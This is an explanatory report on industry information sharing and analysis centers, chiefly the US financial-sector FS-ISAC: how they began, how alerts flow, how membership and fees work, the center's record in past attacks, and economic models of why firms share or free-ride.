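# Sector information sharing and analysis centers and their track record

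## What a sector sharing center is and how the idea began

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a body, usually a nonprofit, through which organizations in the same industry share warnings about attacks and weaknesses, even though many of them compete with one another. Its staff collect reports from members and outside sources, check them and send out alerts. In the United States, banks, electric utilities, airlines, carmakers, hospitals and state governments all have one. Most centers deal with emergencies of every kind, including physical ones, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight — What Is an ISAC?* But the idea began with computer attacks, and most of what follows is about them.

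A criminal group that finds a way into one bank's payment system has good reason to try the same method at other banks, which probably run similar software. The first victim therefore has information that its rivals need quickly. McCarthy, Harnett and colleagues (2014) based their case for sector sharing centers on the grounds that a threat one company faces today may well reach others in its industry tomorrow, in *Assessment of the Information Sharing and Analysis Center Model*, a study for the US highway safety agency. The security specialist Tony Sager described the aim as turning "one organization's detection" into "another's prevention".

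The victim has much less reason to speak up. Gregory Baer, then an assistant secretary at the US Treasury, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2000 that a company under a crippling attack does not instinctively publicize its problems and "help its competitors avoid the same fate". A bank that admits to a break-in risks its reputation, while its rivals benefit from the warning. An ISAC is meant to get victims to share the information anyway, through a channel they trust.

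### One center, then one for each sector

In July 1996 President Clinton set up a commission on critical infrastructure, the power grids, banks, telephone networks and other systems the country depends on. *Critical Infrastructures* (Moteff, 2001), a review for the Congressional Research Service, summarizes the commission's October 1997 findings. The commission saw no immediate crisis, but it noted that private companies owned much of the infrastructure and that the tools for attacking it were easy to get. It called for closer cooperation between government and industry, including information clearinghouses.

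Clinton responded on May 22, 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63). In the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), he told officials to "strongly encourage the creation of a private sector information sharing and analysis center". This meant one center for all of private industry, although later accounts, including that of McCarthy and colleagues, often say he asked every sector to set up its own. The center was to be the counterpart of a new warning center at the FBI. Companies would send it reports, and its staff would remove sensitive details and pass the results to industry and the FBI. The center would also pass FBI warnings to industry.

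Clinton left the center's design to industry but suggested modeling it on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency that tracks outbreaks. Under this model, the center would compile baseline statistics and a library of past cases, and it would have no part in regulation or law enforcement. Clinton preferred voluntary participation and reserved regulation for a "material failure of the market".

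Moteff reported that by June 2001 officials had dropped the single center in favor of one per sector, and that progress was mixed. Some industries consisted of many small or local operators with nobody to represent them. In others, officials were asking competitors to cooperate, which raised doubts about trust and antitrust law, and companies did not know whether the public could demand to see what they told the government. Clinton had ordered studies of the legal obstacles in 1998. Congress dealt with some of them in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which gives firms that share threat data some protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims.

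The financial industry opened the first center in October 1999, through a limited liability company formed by twenty-two of the largest banks, securities firms, insurers and investment companies. Speaking for the Federal Reserve, Ferguson (1999) welcomed the center in *Statement of Roger W. Ferguson, Jr* and linked it to the recent cooperation between banks and regulators in preparing their computers for the year 2000.

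Telephone companies had less to build because a government-industry body, the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications, already handled disruptions to the network. The NSTAC, the industry committee that advises the president, records in its history *Telecommunications Information Sharing and Analysis Center* that its members judged in 1999 that the center was already doing an ISAC's main work. The National Security Council agreed in January 2000, and the center began operating as an ISAC that March. The financial firms hired a contractor to gather and analyze data centrally, whereas each telephone company watched its own network and brought suspected break-ins to the group. Electric utilities chose an arrangement similar to the telephone companies'.

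*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a July 2004 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, lists 15 centers with their founding dates, including electricity (October 2000), information technology (December 2000), water (December 2002) and the states (January 2003). The centers varied in design and funding. Some charged fees for tiers of service, trade associations ran others, and several relied on grants, contracts or members' unpaid work. Federal money came in early, including $2 million that the Environmental Protection Agency gave the water center in March 2004.

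The centers formed a council in 2003, now the National Council of ISACs, to pass information between sectors and deal with government. GAO's April 2004 testimony, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, mentions an "ISAC Council" that 11 centers had created, presumably the same body. The council's 2026 home page gives its membership as 28 organizations, up from 27 in December 2021. This is the closest thing to an official US count, but it is only approximate, because the council's *Member ISACs* page has just 26 entries, one of which is a chemical industry trade association that hosts a sharing forum. The newest member to be announced, in July 2026, is K12 SIX, a center for schools.

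The model spread outside the United States partly through membership, since the water center has utilities in Canada, Australia and New Zealand and the aviation center takes in companies worldwide. The European Union has also promoted its own centers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes them in *Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs)* as nonprofit hubs supported by the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law. It lists the centers it has worked with but gives no total. Major Cities for Europe's *Introduction of the EU City and Regions Information Sharing and Analysis Center* describes one of them, which had 30 cities and 11 regions from 21 member states in 2025. Its members share their most sensitive knowledge person to person and see using little technology as a strength.

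### How a warning travels

McCarthy and colleagues found that most centers work in much the same way. A member or another trusted source reports an incident. The center's staff verify it, remove anything that would identify the source, and alert the members, who can then protect their own systems.

*Firm Hired by Banks, Brokers Wards Off Hackers*, an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, describes a warning from the financial center's first year. Early on July 6, 2000, the center's contractor in Virginia found on a hacker's website a program for flooding bank firewalls with traffic. Staff sent a short alert by fax, pager and e-mail to more than 300 security officers and network administrators, who logged in to a protected site for details and advice on defending their systems. No attack followed. The newspaper credited the warning, but nobody can know whether anyone would have used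 the program against a bank that morning.

The contractor's own staff found the program while searching hacker sites, and no bank had reported it. At the time, nearly 40 companies holding about 90% of the industry's assets belonged to the center, and together they sent in two or three reports a day.

A company that can stay anonymous will share more, since it risks less. But Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) point out in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a manual from the US standards institute NIST, that recipients may trust a report less when they don't know its source, and cannot tell whether two anonymous reports are independent sightings or the same one reported twice. In an earlier sharing group for US defense contractors, members did much of their sharing under their own names and kept the names inside the group, according to NDISAC, the center that succeeded it.

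### The working vocabulary

An *indicator* is a technical trace of an attack that others can search for or block. Examples are the internet address of a server an attacker uses to control compromised machines, the subject line of a malicious e-mail, or a file's "hash", a short string of characters that identifies it. Indicators are easy to act on, but an attacker can often change them with little effort.

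*Threat intelligence* is information that analysts have combined and interpreted to help someone make a decision. The malicious subject line is an indicator, while an example of threat intelligence is a report that the same group has sent such e-mails to payroll staff at five regional banks and targets wire transfers once it gets in.

A *member submission* is a report that a member sends its center about something it has seen itself, such as a utility's report of a strange login on its own network. A forwarded government bulletin is not a member submission, but totals of "items shared" often count both.

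*Free-riding* means benefiting from what others share or pay for while contributing little or nothing, as when a bank reads every alert for ten years and never sends one. Even firms that ignore the alerts benefit somewhat because, as Johnson and colleagues note, each security hole a firm closes leaves attackers fewer ways to spread.

The *Traffic Light Protocol* (TLP) is a set of color labels that senders use to tell recipients how widely they may share information. FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, maintains it. The definitions below follow version 2.0, as given in the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The examples are invented.

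| Label | Who may have the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it | A security chief tells a closed meeting that an intruder is still inside the bank's network |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organization, where people need to know | A description of a flaw in one member's payment system |
| AMBER | The recipient's organization and its clients, where they need to know | Signs of a break-in that a firm should check for on its customers' machines |
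| GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | A summary of the tricks criminals are using on hospitals this month |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to install a software update |

CLEAR replaced the older label WHITE in August 2022. AMBER causes the most trouble inside an ISAC. Under CISA's guidance, a center's management may pass AMBER information to the members if the sender addressed it to the center, but an ordinary member who receives it may not forward it to fellow members. Under AMBER+STRICT, even the management must ask the sender first. A cautious choice of label can therefore keep a warning from most of the sector, although a firm may still use AMBER+STRICT information to protect a subsidiary as long as it does not share the information with the subsidiary. These rules are not legally binding. They work because members have agreed to respect them and would presumably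 lose the others' confidence if they did not.

*Machine-readable feeds* carry indicators in a form that software can use directly. An analyst has to copy an attacker's address from an e-mailed warning into the firewall by hand, but a feed can deliver it there within moments. The two main standards are STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information). STIX is a common format for recording, for example, that a certain address belongs to a certain attacker. TAXII is the method one organization's computer uses to fetch such records from another's. The standards body OASIS Open (2021) approved version 2.1 of both in July 2021. Johnson and colleagues warn that a high-volume feed can swamp a firm that lacks the staff and tools to handle it.

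### Three things an ISAC is not

Unlike a *national computer emergency team*, which works for a government and serves a whole country, an ISAC belongs to its sector and is by design outside the federal government. The distinction is not always clear. The US communications center is still a joint venture of industry and government, and the center for universities and research networks is also their emergency response team.

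A *mandatory incident report* goes to an authority that can investigate or punish the sender, while a member's submission to an ISAC goes to peers and is normally voluntary. A bank may have to report an incident to its regulator and also choose to share it with its peers. McCarthy and colleagues add that an ISAC's promise of anonymity does not cover anything a company is legally required to report. Baer objected that relying on regulators was too slow, since a rule about reporting intrusions does nothing to stop an attack that spreads in hours.

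ISACs most closely resemble the *commercial threat feed*, in which a security company sells indicators to anyone who pays and its customers need not deal with one another. ISACs also charge fees, many of them distribute commercial data, and the financial center hired a commercial firm to run its first operation. But an ISAC's members govern it and are supposed to supply information as well as receive it, though this difference shrinks where members submit little.

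The centers also claim to be faster than government. The National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs* credits many of them with a record of "responding to and sharing actionable and relevant information more quickly than government partners", but gives no times or cases. McCarthy and colleagues took the centers' longevity, and the founding of new ones, as the best measure of their success, but that measure doesn't show whether alerts arrive in time to stop anything. Much also depends on who receives the alerts. The financial center's contractor knew that software for flooding websites was in circulation before attackers used it on Yahoo and other sites in February 2000. A news report faulted the center for not telling other industries or regulators; the contractor replied that it had put out a press release the day before, to no effect. Later sections test the claim of speed sector by sector,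 because it is a large part of the case for giving any new industry a center, including the developers of the most capable AI models.

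## Finance: how rival banks share alerts

Large US banks, insurers and securities firms opened the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in October 1999. It now has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. Many members compete for the same customers, and most answer to regulators who can penalize them for poor security. FS-ISAC deals with both obstacles to sharing mainly by controlling who receives what information.

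### The path of one phishing report

Suppose a clerk who handles wire transfers at a mid-sized Ohio bank gets an e-mail that seems to come from the bank's software supplier. It asks her to renew a security certificate and links to a copy of the supplier's login page. She types in her password, then becomes suspicious and calls the security desk. An analyst there locks her account and collects the indicators: the sender's address, the subject line, the web address of the fake page and the hash of a file the page tried to install. The steps that follow come from the version of FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* that took effect in 2022.

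The report counts as a member submission because it concerns an attack on the analyst's own bank. If he had only read about the e-mail on a security website, FS-ISAC would not count it and would want him to mention it in Connect, its members' chat service. No rule requires him to report the attack, but if he does, he can enter it in Share, the online system that holds FS-ISAC's alerts, e-mail it to the center's staff or post it to a members' mailing list.

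Software checks that the report comes from a genuine member. Every user signs in with a personal account and a second proof of identity, and colleagues may not share accounts. The check matters because a criminal who managed to post a false alert could list the address of a real payment network as hostile and get banks to block it.

The software also extracts the indicators from the text and looks them up in subscription databases and the center's earlier reports, a step security staff call enrichment. It might find that somebody registered the fake web address two days ago and that another member reported the same server last week. The Ohio analyst may have had no way of knowing about that report. If he had e-mailed his own report, FS-ISAC's staff would have processed it by hand before issuing an alert.

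A member of FS-ISAC's staff then reviews the submission. Software may not detect, for instance, that one of the reported addresses belongs to the real supplier whose logo the fake page copied, and that blocking it would cut banks off from a system they need. The rules set no time limit for the review, a notable gap given how much centers emphasize their speed.

The report also needs a Traffic Light Protocol label. The Ohio analyst was in a hurry and did not choose one, so the rules make it AMBER. The standard version of AMBER lets an organization warn its clients, but FS-ISAC's version lets a recipient tell only colleagues who need to know and contractors who help protect the firm under a duty of confidentiality. Another bank that receives the alert therefore could not forward the fake web address to a business customer who uses the same supplier. If the analyst had chosen GREEN, members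 could have passed the warning to peers and to partners in government and other critical industries.

FS-ISAC now publishes the alert in Share without the Ohio bank's name, unless the bank has explicitly agreed to be named. The alert describes the threat, rates its severity and recommends what to do. FS-ISAC sends it to preset groups based on members' tier, region and interests, so a warning about threats to wire-transfer staff might go to payments specialists. A security officer in Oregon can then search her own bank's mail for the subject line. If she finds it, she can submit her own report, and FS-ISAC can link the two.

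FS-ISAC sends indicators directly to some members' software, so those members don't need to read the alert. These automated feeds use either the STIX and TAXII standards or MISP, an open-source system for exchanging threat data. Members have to request a feed, and FS-ISAC closes any feed account that goes unused for 90 days. In a major crisis, the center can also contact members directly and hold a conference call, but it would not do either for an ordinary phishing e-mail.

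### Keeping regulators out and prices off the table

The Ohio bank has good reason to worry about how its regulator would react to the story. An examiner might ask why a stolen password was enough to threaten the wire-transfer system. FS-ISAC therefore bars regulators and supervisors from its channels, except for specifically authorized staff who need the information, for example to protect their own agency's computers from attack.

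The exception may be fairly wide in practice. The OCC, the US Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, announced in an undated purchasing notice that it would renew its "Gold" memberships in FS-ISAC, with accounts for 50 people. The memberships included member submissions, a directory of member contacts and a place on committees and working groups. The notice does not limit the accounts to people who defend the OCC's own network, although its contract with FS-ISAC may well do so. In 2004, by contrast, no regulator or other government agency had access, according to *FS/ISAC a Good Deal for Financial Services Security* (2004), an article in CU Times, a trade newspaper for credit unions. Banks now have to trust regulators to keep the regulators' own security staff apart from their examiners.

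FS-ISAC also manages CERES, a separate forum for regulators and central banks. Agencies that subscribe do not become members of FS-ISAC, and what they submit stays inside the forum unless they agree to share it more widely. They can submit anonymously, as banks can. FS-ISAC assures them that journalists cannot use the US Freedom of Information Act to obtain the database, because a private body controls it.

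FS-ISAC staff work closely with government agencies other than the banks' own supervisors. Two are liaisons to CISA and two to a program of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and FS-ISAC has an agreement to pass on updates from Europol, the EU's police agency. Members receive warnings from these agencies fairly freely. FS-ISAC shares information with the agencies only if the originator explicitly agrees, and even then it leaves out the originator's name. If the Ohio bank consented, CISA would learn that some financial firm had seen a fake login page at a certain address.

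FS-ISAC acknowledges that its promise of confidentiality has limits. A court or agency can compel anyone who holds confidential information to produce it. The holder must first try to warn FS-ISAC, if the law allows, so that the center or the affected firms can ask a judge to limit the disclosure. Anonymity also fails if the wording of a report identifies the bank that wrote it, for example by describing an attack on its unusual branch network.

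Competitors raise a different legal problem, because executives from rival banks who meet regularly to exchange confidential information look a lot like a cartel. The rules prohibit members from discussing any firm's prices, terms, sales or business plans, including their own. Nobody may use the center to organize a boycott or to recommend for or against a vendor's product. Each member must decide alone what a warning means for its purchases. The Ohio bank can report that criminals are imitating its software supplier, or that the supplier's software has a flaw, but it may not urge other banks to switch.

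The ban on recommendations matters more than it used to. Valerie Abend, who became chief executive in September 2025, asked more than 200 members and partners for their views, and their greatest concern was the growing risk from critical technology suppliers. FS-ISAC can tell members that a supplier has a problem and how to limit the damage, but it cannot organize a mass departure of customers, which is probably what would worry a careless supplier most. Some of those suppliers take part in the center, which gives members quick access to them during an incident but may make frank criticism harder.

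Companies that sell security products can join as affiliates, but they cannot use Share or Connect, so a bank that describes a break-in to its peers should not get sales calls about it from vendors.

Under FS-ISAC's rules, the board reviews any breach of the antitrust guidelines and may expel the member, which loses whatever remains of its annual fee. A firm that leaves for any reason still may not share the AMBER or RED information it received. Disputes that go further must go to private arbitration in New York, Paris or Singapore, and normally neither side may disclose even that the case exists, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether FS-ISAC has ever expelled anyone. The threat of expulsion probably works mainly because a bank's security chief would not want to lose the trust of counterparts at other banks.

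### What the center knows and the members do not

Members who read the phishing alert do not know which bank sent it, but FS-ISAC does, because it had to check the sender. This partly solves the double-counting problem that Johnson and colleagues raised about anonymous reports. FS-ISAC can tell whether two reports are independent sightings and can say so in the alert, though recipients cannot verify this themselves.

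FS-ISAC can also see which members contribute and which only read. Members nominate themselves for its Threat Intelligence Committees, and FS-ISAC chooses among them based partly on expertise and partly on how much they share. There is one committee each for the Americas, for Asia-Pacific, and for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Each sets the official threat level for its region, and the global level is the average of the three.

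A committee seat is a modest reward, and small firms cannot earn one. FS-ISAC's *Member Benefits* for 2025 restricts the committees to the upper five of nine membership tiers, so a credit union in a lower tier would be ineligible even if it sent in a report every day. No rule sets a minimum number of submissions, and a large bank that sent in nothing would lose little beyond its chance of a seat. FS-ISAC also gives annual awards to people who share intelligence and knowledge. The 2025 winners worked for Citi, Fifth Third Bank, the Mexican bank Banca Mifel and the British investment company M&G. An award lets FS-ISAC thank a firm publicly without revealing which attacks it reported.

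On Connect, by contrast, staff from different firms chat directly. The rules guarantee anonymity only in published alerts, so people who talk there regularly presumably get to know who is useful. In its *FAQs*, FS-ISAC promises more broadly not to attribute any data to a member without permission, but members can still draw their own conclusions.

### What members pay and what they get

In 2004 firms could choose among five membership levels, and even a large bank could in principle have taken the free one. Free basic membership included critical alerts by e-mail for up to two people, a page for submitting reports anonymously and participation in quick polls. The other four levels cost from $750 to $49,950 a year, CU Times reported.

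According to FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023), annual dues now depend on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which the center judges by criteria such as assets, revenue and the number of customers for whom the firm clears trades. Its 2025 benefits chart, which gives no prices, assigns firms to tiers by industry and by assets, revenue or money under management. This system is much closer to a tax than the old menu was, though banks can still choose not to join.

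| Tier | Accounts on Share | Automated feeds | Threat committee | Monthly meeting of security chiefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (North America only) | 1 | No | No | No |
| 7 (North America only) | 3 | No | No | No |
| 6 | 4 | Extra fee | No | No |
| 5 | 10 | Extra fee | No | No |
| 4 | 25 | Extra fee | Eligible | No |
| 3 | 50 | Included | Eligible | Yes |
| 2 | 75 | Included | Eligible | Yes |
| 1 | 100 | Included | Eligible | Yes |
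| S | Unlimited | Included | Eligible | Yes |

The Ohio bank's report helps some recipients more than others, depending on their tier. At a tier 1 bank, software can block the fake login page as soon as the feed delivers the address. At a tier 8 credit union, one employee has a Share account, and the page stays unblocked until that person, who may be on vacation, reads the alert and copies the address into the credit union's defenses. This arrangement is understandable, since many small institutions have no equipment that could use a feed, but the firms with the fewest people to make up for delays get the slowest service.

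FS-ISAC has a status below its membership tiers, Critical Notification Only Participant, for US institutions with less than $1 billion in assets that want only the most serious warnings. These participants do not use the members' platforms, so they receive alerts without taking part in the exchange that produces them. FS-ISAC has in effect accepted some free-riding, probably because criminals who get into a small bank can use it to reach others. It has also looked for ways to share alerts beyond its membership. Banking Exchange's undated article *FS-ISAC to share threat data through Fed* reports that Bill Nelson, then the center's chief executive, welcomed an arrangement with the Federal Reserve Banks as a way to broaden its reach.

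FS-ISAC's income has grown about twelvefold since 2011. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the tax returns in ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4.1 | 3.5 | +0.6 |
| 2013 | 7.5 | 7.3 | +0.2 |
| 2016 | 24.0 | 23.0 | +1.0 |
| 2019 | 39.2 | 41.2 | −2.0 |
| 2021 | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.7 |
| 2022 | 45.4 | 35.4 | +10.0 |
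| 2024 | 50.9 | 45.9 | +5.0 |

In 2024 almost 98% of the center's revenue came from services, which include membership fees, and none came from grants or donations. The center ran a deficit every year from 2018 to 2021, and at the end of 2020 it owed about $1.2 million more than it owned. By the end of 2024 it had net assets of $21.3 million. Salaries and executive pay made up 38% of spending that year, and the chief executive earned about $1.5 million.

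FS-ISAC had more than 7,000 members in October 2016, according to Fortune's *U.S. Banking Group Forms Unit Aimed at Reducing Cyber Risk* (2016), and an undated FS-ISAC fact sheet for credit unions lists nearly 7,000 financial firms. The current figure, from the end of 2025, is more than 5,000. FS-ISAC has not said why it is lower. Mergers may account for some of the difference, and the earlier totals may have included small institutions that received only critical notices, a group the 2022 rules treat separately.

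Revenue doubled while the number of member firms fell, so revenue per firm rose from about $3,400 in 2016 to about $10,000 in 2024. These averages don't show what a typical member pays, because the largest banks presumably pay many times the average and revenue includes more than dues. In 2016 FS-ISAC also sold security services to a few industries outside finance, according to the tax return in Siviq's *Fs-Isac Inc*, and spent $4.3 million on conferences and meetings, nearly a fifth of its budget. Its payroll in 2024 included the heads of Sheltered Harbor, an industry program for protecting backup copies of customers' account data, and FDX, which develops standards for sharing financial data.

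### Who runs it

The members elect a board, which sets the rules. FS-ISAC's *Board of Directors* listed 17 directors in November 2026, and all but the center's chief executive came from member firms. Stephen Sparkes of TD Bank chaired the board. Citi, JPMorganChase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo each had a seat, as did the European firms ING, AXA and Lloyds. No director came from a credit union. Separate boards oversee the center's European and British subsidiaries.

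FS-ISAC's directors are unpaid and do not run it from day to day. On its 2016 tax return, the center estimated that each of its 15 directors spent an average of 12 minutes a week on the job. The paid staff therefore have a great deal of discretion, including over the review of submissions. Their leadership has changed quickly in recent years. FS-ISAC (2025) announced Abend's appointment in September 2025 as part of a planned succession, and in 2026 the center replaced her with John Denning, who had joined as its security chief in January 2024.

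### The record in three episodes

When attackers flooded Yahoo and other large websites with traffic in February 2000, banks in the center, then four months old, reportedly already had warnings about the software involved. The members had paid for this service, but it did not help the companies that went offline. The contractor's press release was a poor substitute for calling somebody who could act on the warnings.

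The current rules would allow much the same thing to happen again. A member's warning without a label becomes AMBER and stays inside finance, and FS-ISAC may not pass it to a government partner until the originator agrees. A sender who thinks of it can choose GREEN instead. But FS-ISAC now has staff working with CISA and the British authorities whose job is to ask the originator for permission.

A much longer test began in September 2012, when a group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters started flooding the websites of American banks. Bank of America's site faltered on September 18 and JPMorgan Chase's the next day. According to news reports at the time, FS-ISAC raised its threat level from "elevated" to "high" on September 19, too late to help the first victim and probably the second. The following week the group attacked Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and PNC. It had publicly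 named them as its next targets, but their customers still had trouble reaching their websites. The campaign continued until the middle of 2013, and in March 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over attacks on 46 companies, mostly in finance, that cost the victims tens of millions of dollars.

Those three banks had an unusually good warning, which gave them the attacker, the method and the approximate date. But a bank that knows a flood of traffic is coming still needs enough capacity to absorb it or a contractor who can filter it out. Technical details from earlier victims could help with the filtering but could not add capacity. The Wall Street Journal's *Banks Face 'Hacktivist' Cyberattacks* reported that FS-ISAC and the security company Akamai counted 154% more of these attacks against financial firms in 2023 than in 2022, though Akamai sells protection against them and has an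 interest in the number.

The attacks on the banks seem to have helped FS-ISAC gain members. Its revenue rose from $5.2 million in 2012 to $17.7 million in 2015. Other large thefts and break-ins made news in those years, so the attacks were probably only part of the reason.

The most recent episode concerns North Korean computer workers who use false identities to get remote jobs at Western companies, where they earn money for their government and sometimes steal data. FS-ISAC says in its review of 2025 that two of its reports on the scheme helped a member firm identify an impostor who had applied for 12 of its developer and engineering jobs. A warning can be enough in such cases, because a firm that knows what to look for in an application can turn the person down at almost no cost and without special equipment.

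FS-ISAC chose this example and did not name the firm, so outsiders cannot check it or find out whether the firm would have caught the impostor without help. The same applies to another member's account in the review, in which FS-ISAC passed on news of a supplier's data breach early enough for the firm to act before the first articles appeared. Banks are more willing to report attacks anonymously, but that anonymity also keeps the center from proving its successes. A third case mainly promotes FS-ISAC's publications. One of its public guides helped a member trace and stop a fraud in which criminals used malicious online ads to take six- and seven-figure sums from the member's clients.

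The center could give firmer evidence without naming anyone, such as the number of member submissions, the share of members who sent any, and the time between a submission and an alert. It left these figures out of the same review, where it counted about 5,000 people at its in-person events and 68,000 at virtual ones. It also reported only a brief rise in threat levels, caused partly by Scattered Spider, a loose group of hackers known for tricking help desks into resetting passwords. In 2000, the center's contractor did disclose how many reports came in each day.

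FS-ISAC gives a response time for one of the services it launched in 2025, Rapid Response Calls, which put members in touch with people who have first-hand information "within hours of incident announcements". The calls are useful when a major supplier is in trouble, but that time is counted from the public announcement. Members therefore get better advice than the news offers, but not the early warning that was the original reason for having a center.

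### Why the biggest banks formed a smaller group

In October 2016 FS-ISAC announced a new unit, the Financial Systemic Analysis & Resilience Center (FSARC), which grew out of a meeting of eight banks. Six were the country's biggest, according to SecurityWeek: JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. The other two, State Street and BNY Mellon, are custody banks, which hold securities for other investors. The unit was to look for threats to the whole financial system, using more sophisticated techniques than the rest of FS-ISAC, and to work more closely with the government.

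All eight banks already belonged to the larger center, along with some 7,000 other firms. They formed a separate group partly because their problems differ from those of a credit union. If a custody bank cannot settle trades for two days, firms all over the world are in difficulty, and the other big banks are among the first affected. The big banks' feeds would handle the Ohio bank's phishing report automatically, along with many others. These banks also have large security departments and probably gain less from alerts simplified for a general audience.

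The other part is trust. The group's purpose was to share details of the banks' internal security, according to American Banker's *A Glimmer of Hope for Cyberthreat Data Sharing*. No sensible bank would describe its weak points to thousands of firms, however good the rules, since one careless or dishonest employee at any of them could leak the description. Leaking an account of how a named bank's payment system might fail would do much more harm than leaking an anonymous list of hostile web addresses, and removing the name does not help much when there are only eight banks it could be. In a group this small, the security chiefs can know one another and would have a fair idea of who had talked.

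In forming FSARC, the banks therefore acknowledged that FS-ISAC suits only some kinds of information, but they were not abandoning it. American Banker described the new group as the latest of a couple dozen that members had formed inside FS-ISAC, and said such groups made sense for institutions with things in common. One person it interviewed said that banks had realized long ago that "we don't compete on safety and soundness". FS-ISAC as a whole handles routine warnings, while the smaller groups handle information that firms would share with only a few others.

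Smaller members have more reason to be uneasy because they depend heavily on what the eight banks choose to pass on. Those banks are among the most frequent targets in the sector and employ some of its best analysts. SecurityWeek noted that they had released only a high-level overview of how the unit would work. Outsiders can't easily tell whether FSARC produced extra warnings for everyone or moved the better ones into a private group.

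FSARC was expensive for its size. Its chief executive, Scott DePasquale, earned $950,000 in 2019, while FS-ISAC paid its own chief executive $836,000, according to the tax returns on ProPublica. Four of the unit's executives together earned about $1.9 million in 2020. None of them appears on FS-ISAC's 2021 return, and its spending on ordinary salaries fell by almost a third from 2020 to 2021. By then the unit had become a separate organization, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, and had opened its membership to large energy companies.

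The move also extended the group beyond a single sector. A big bank and a big power company do not compete, and each would suffer badly if the other failed, so they may have more to tell each other than they have to tell the smallest firms in their own industries. Even so, four of the eight founding banks still held seats on FS-ISAC's board in November 2026.

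## Why firms share or free-ride: models and a survey

FS-ISAC can make reporting safer for a bank, but a bank that never reports pays much the same dues as a bank of the same size that reports every week. Economists began to model the choice of whether to report soon after the first centers opened. In most of their models, firms free-ride unless somebody adds a reward or a penalty, but the reasons differ from model to model, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

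### When a partner's work replaces your own

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, imagined two firms that each guard one set of data, such as customer records. A firm that spends more on security is less likely to suffer a breach, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If its partner shares what it learns, part of the partner's spending protects the firm too. Firm 1 picks its own spending, x₁, to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

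P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

L₁ is what a breach would cost firm 1, and P is the probability of a breach. The partner spends x₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of its security work, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

In the simplest version, a dollar of security work shared by another firm replaces a dollar of the firm's own. In an example adapted from the paper, a breach would cost either of two identical firms $432,000, and the chance of a breach is 0.5/(0.5z + 1)², where z is the firm's effective security spending in thousands of dollars. A firm on its own minimizes its total cost by spending $10,000. Its chance of a breach is then about 1.4% and its expected loss is $6,000, for a total cost of $16,000. If each firm shares half of its work, each can get the same protection by spending about $6,700, which lowers its total cost to about $12,700.

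If firm 1 stops sharing while its partner continues, the partner gets no help and goes back to spending $10,000. Half of that work still reaches firm 1, which needs to spend only $5,000 itself, so firm 1's total cost falls to $11,000. The partner pays $16,000, the same as if neither firm shared, so it gains nothing by continuing to share. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to choose will share nothing, and in this example both would again pay $16,000.

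This result is striking because the model assumes that disclosure takes no staff time and causes no embarrassment. Gordon and colleagues also deliberately left out any profit a firm might make from a rival's breach. A firm's only reason to withhold information is that a partner who receives it will spend less on security and so have less to share in return. The result therefore depends on the assumption that shared information substitutes for the recipient's own spending, because otherwise a firm would lose nothing by sharing.

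The assumption fits some kinds of information better than others. A rival's full analysis of a new piece of malware can save a bank weeks of work, and the bank may decide that it needs fewer analysts of its own. But it is unlikely to cut its security budget because it received the address of a fake login page.

Compulsory sharing would not solve the whole problem either. If a center forced the two firms to share half of their work, each would still consider only its own losses and spend $6,700, whereas the pair would do best if each spent about $7,800. Sharing can also leave a firm less secure. In another of the paper's examples, a firm that starts to receive information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because the savings outweigh the extra risk, but a government that promotes centers to make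 an industry safer would not achieve its aim.

Gordon and colleagues propose a system of charges. The center would bill each member for the losses other members actually suffered, and pay that member a fixed sum equal to the losses the others would expect if everyone shared information and spent on security as they should. A firm that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the resulting damage. If everyone behaved well, the charges and payments would cancel out on average. But the center would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk. In finance, it might have to bill Citi for a breach at a credit union. Gordon and colleagues also caution that badly designed incentives could encourage breaches.

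### When customers reward the firm that shares

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by including customers in their model. Two firms that sell similar products each decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices.

Sharing can hurt a firm in this model because its reports may leak, causing some customers to leave and a few of those to go to the rival. The paper recounts two incidents that illustrate this risk. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services broke with CERT, a federally funded center that publishes security alerts, after accusing it of passing the company's findings to third parties. In the other, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details on a public mailing list.

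Sharing can also help a firm indirectly, by letting it raise its price. When firm 1 shares, firm 2's security improves and its customers feel safer, so more people want to buy from firm 2 and it raises its price. Firm 1 can then raise its own price too, because its rival has become more expensive. Gal-Or and Ghose find that under these conditions one firm's sharing leads the other to share and invest more, the opposite of the slackening that Gordon and colleagues describe.

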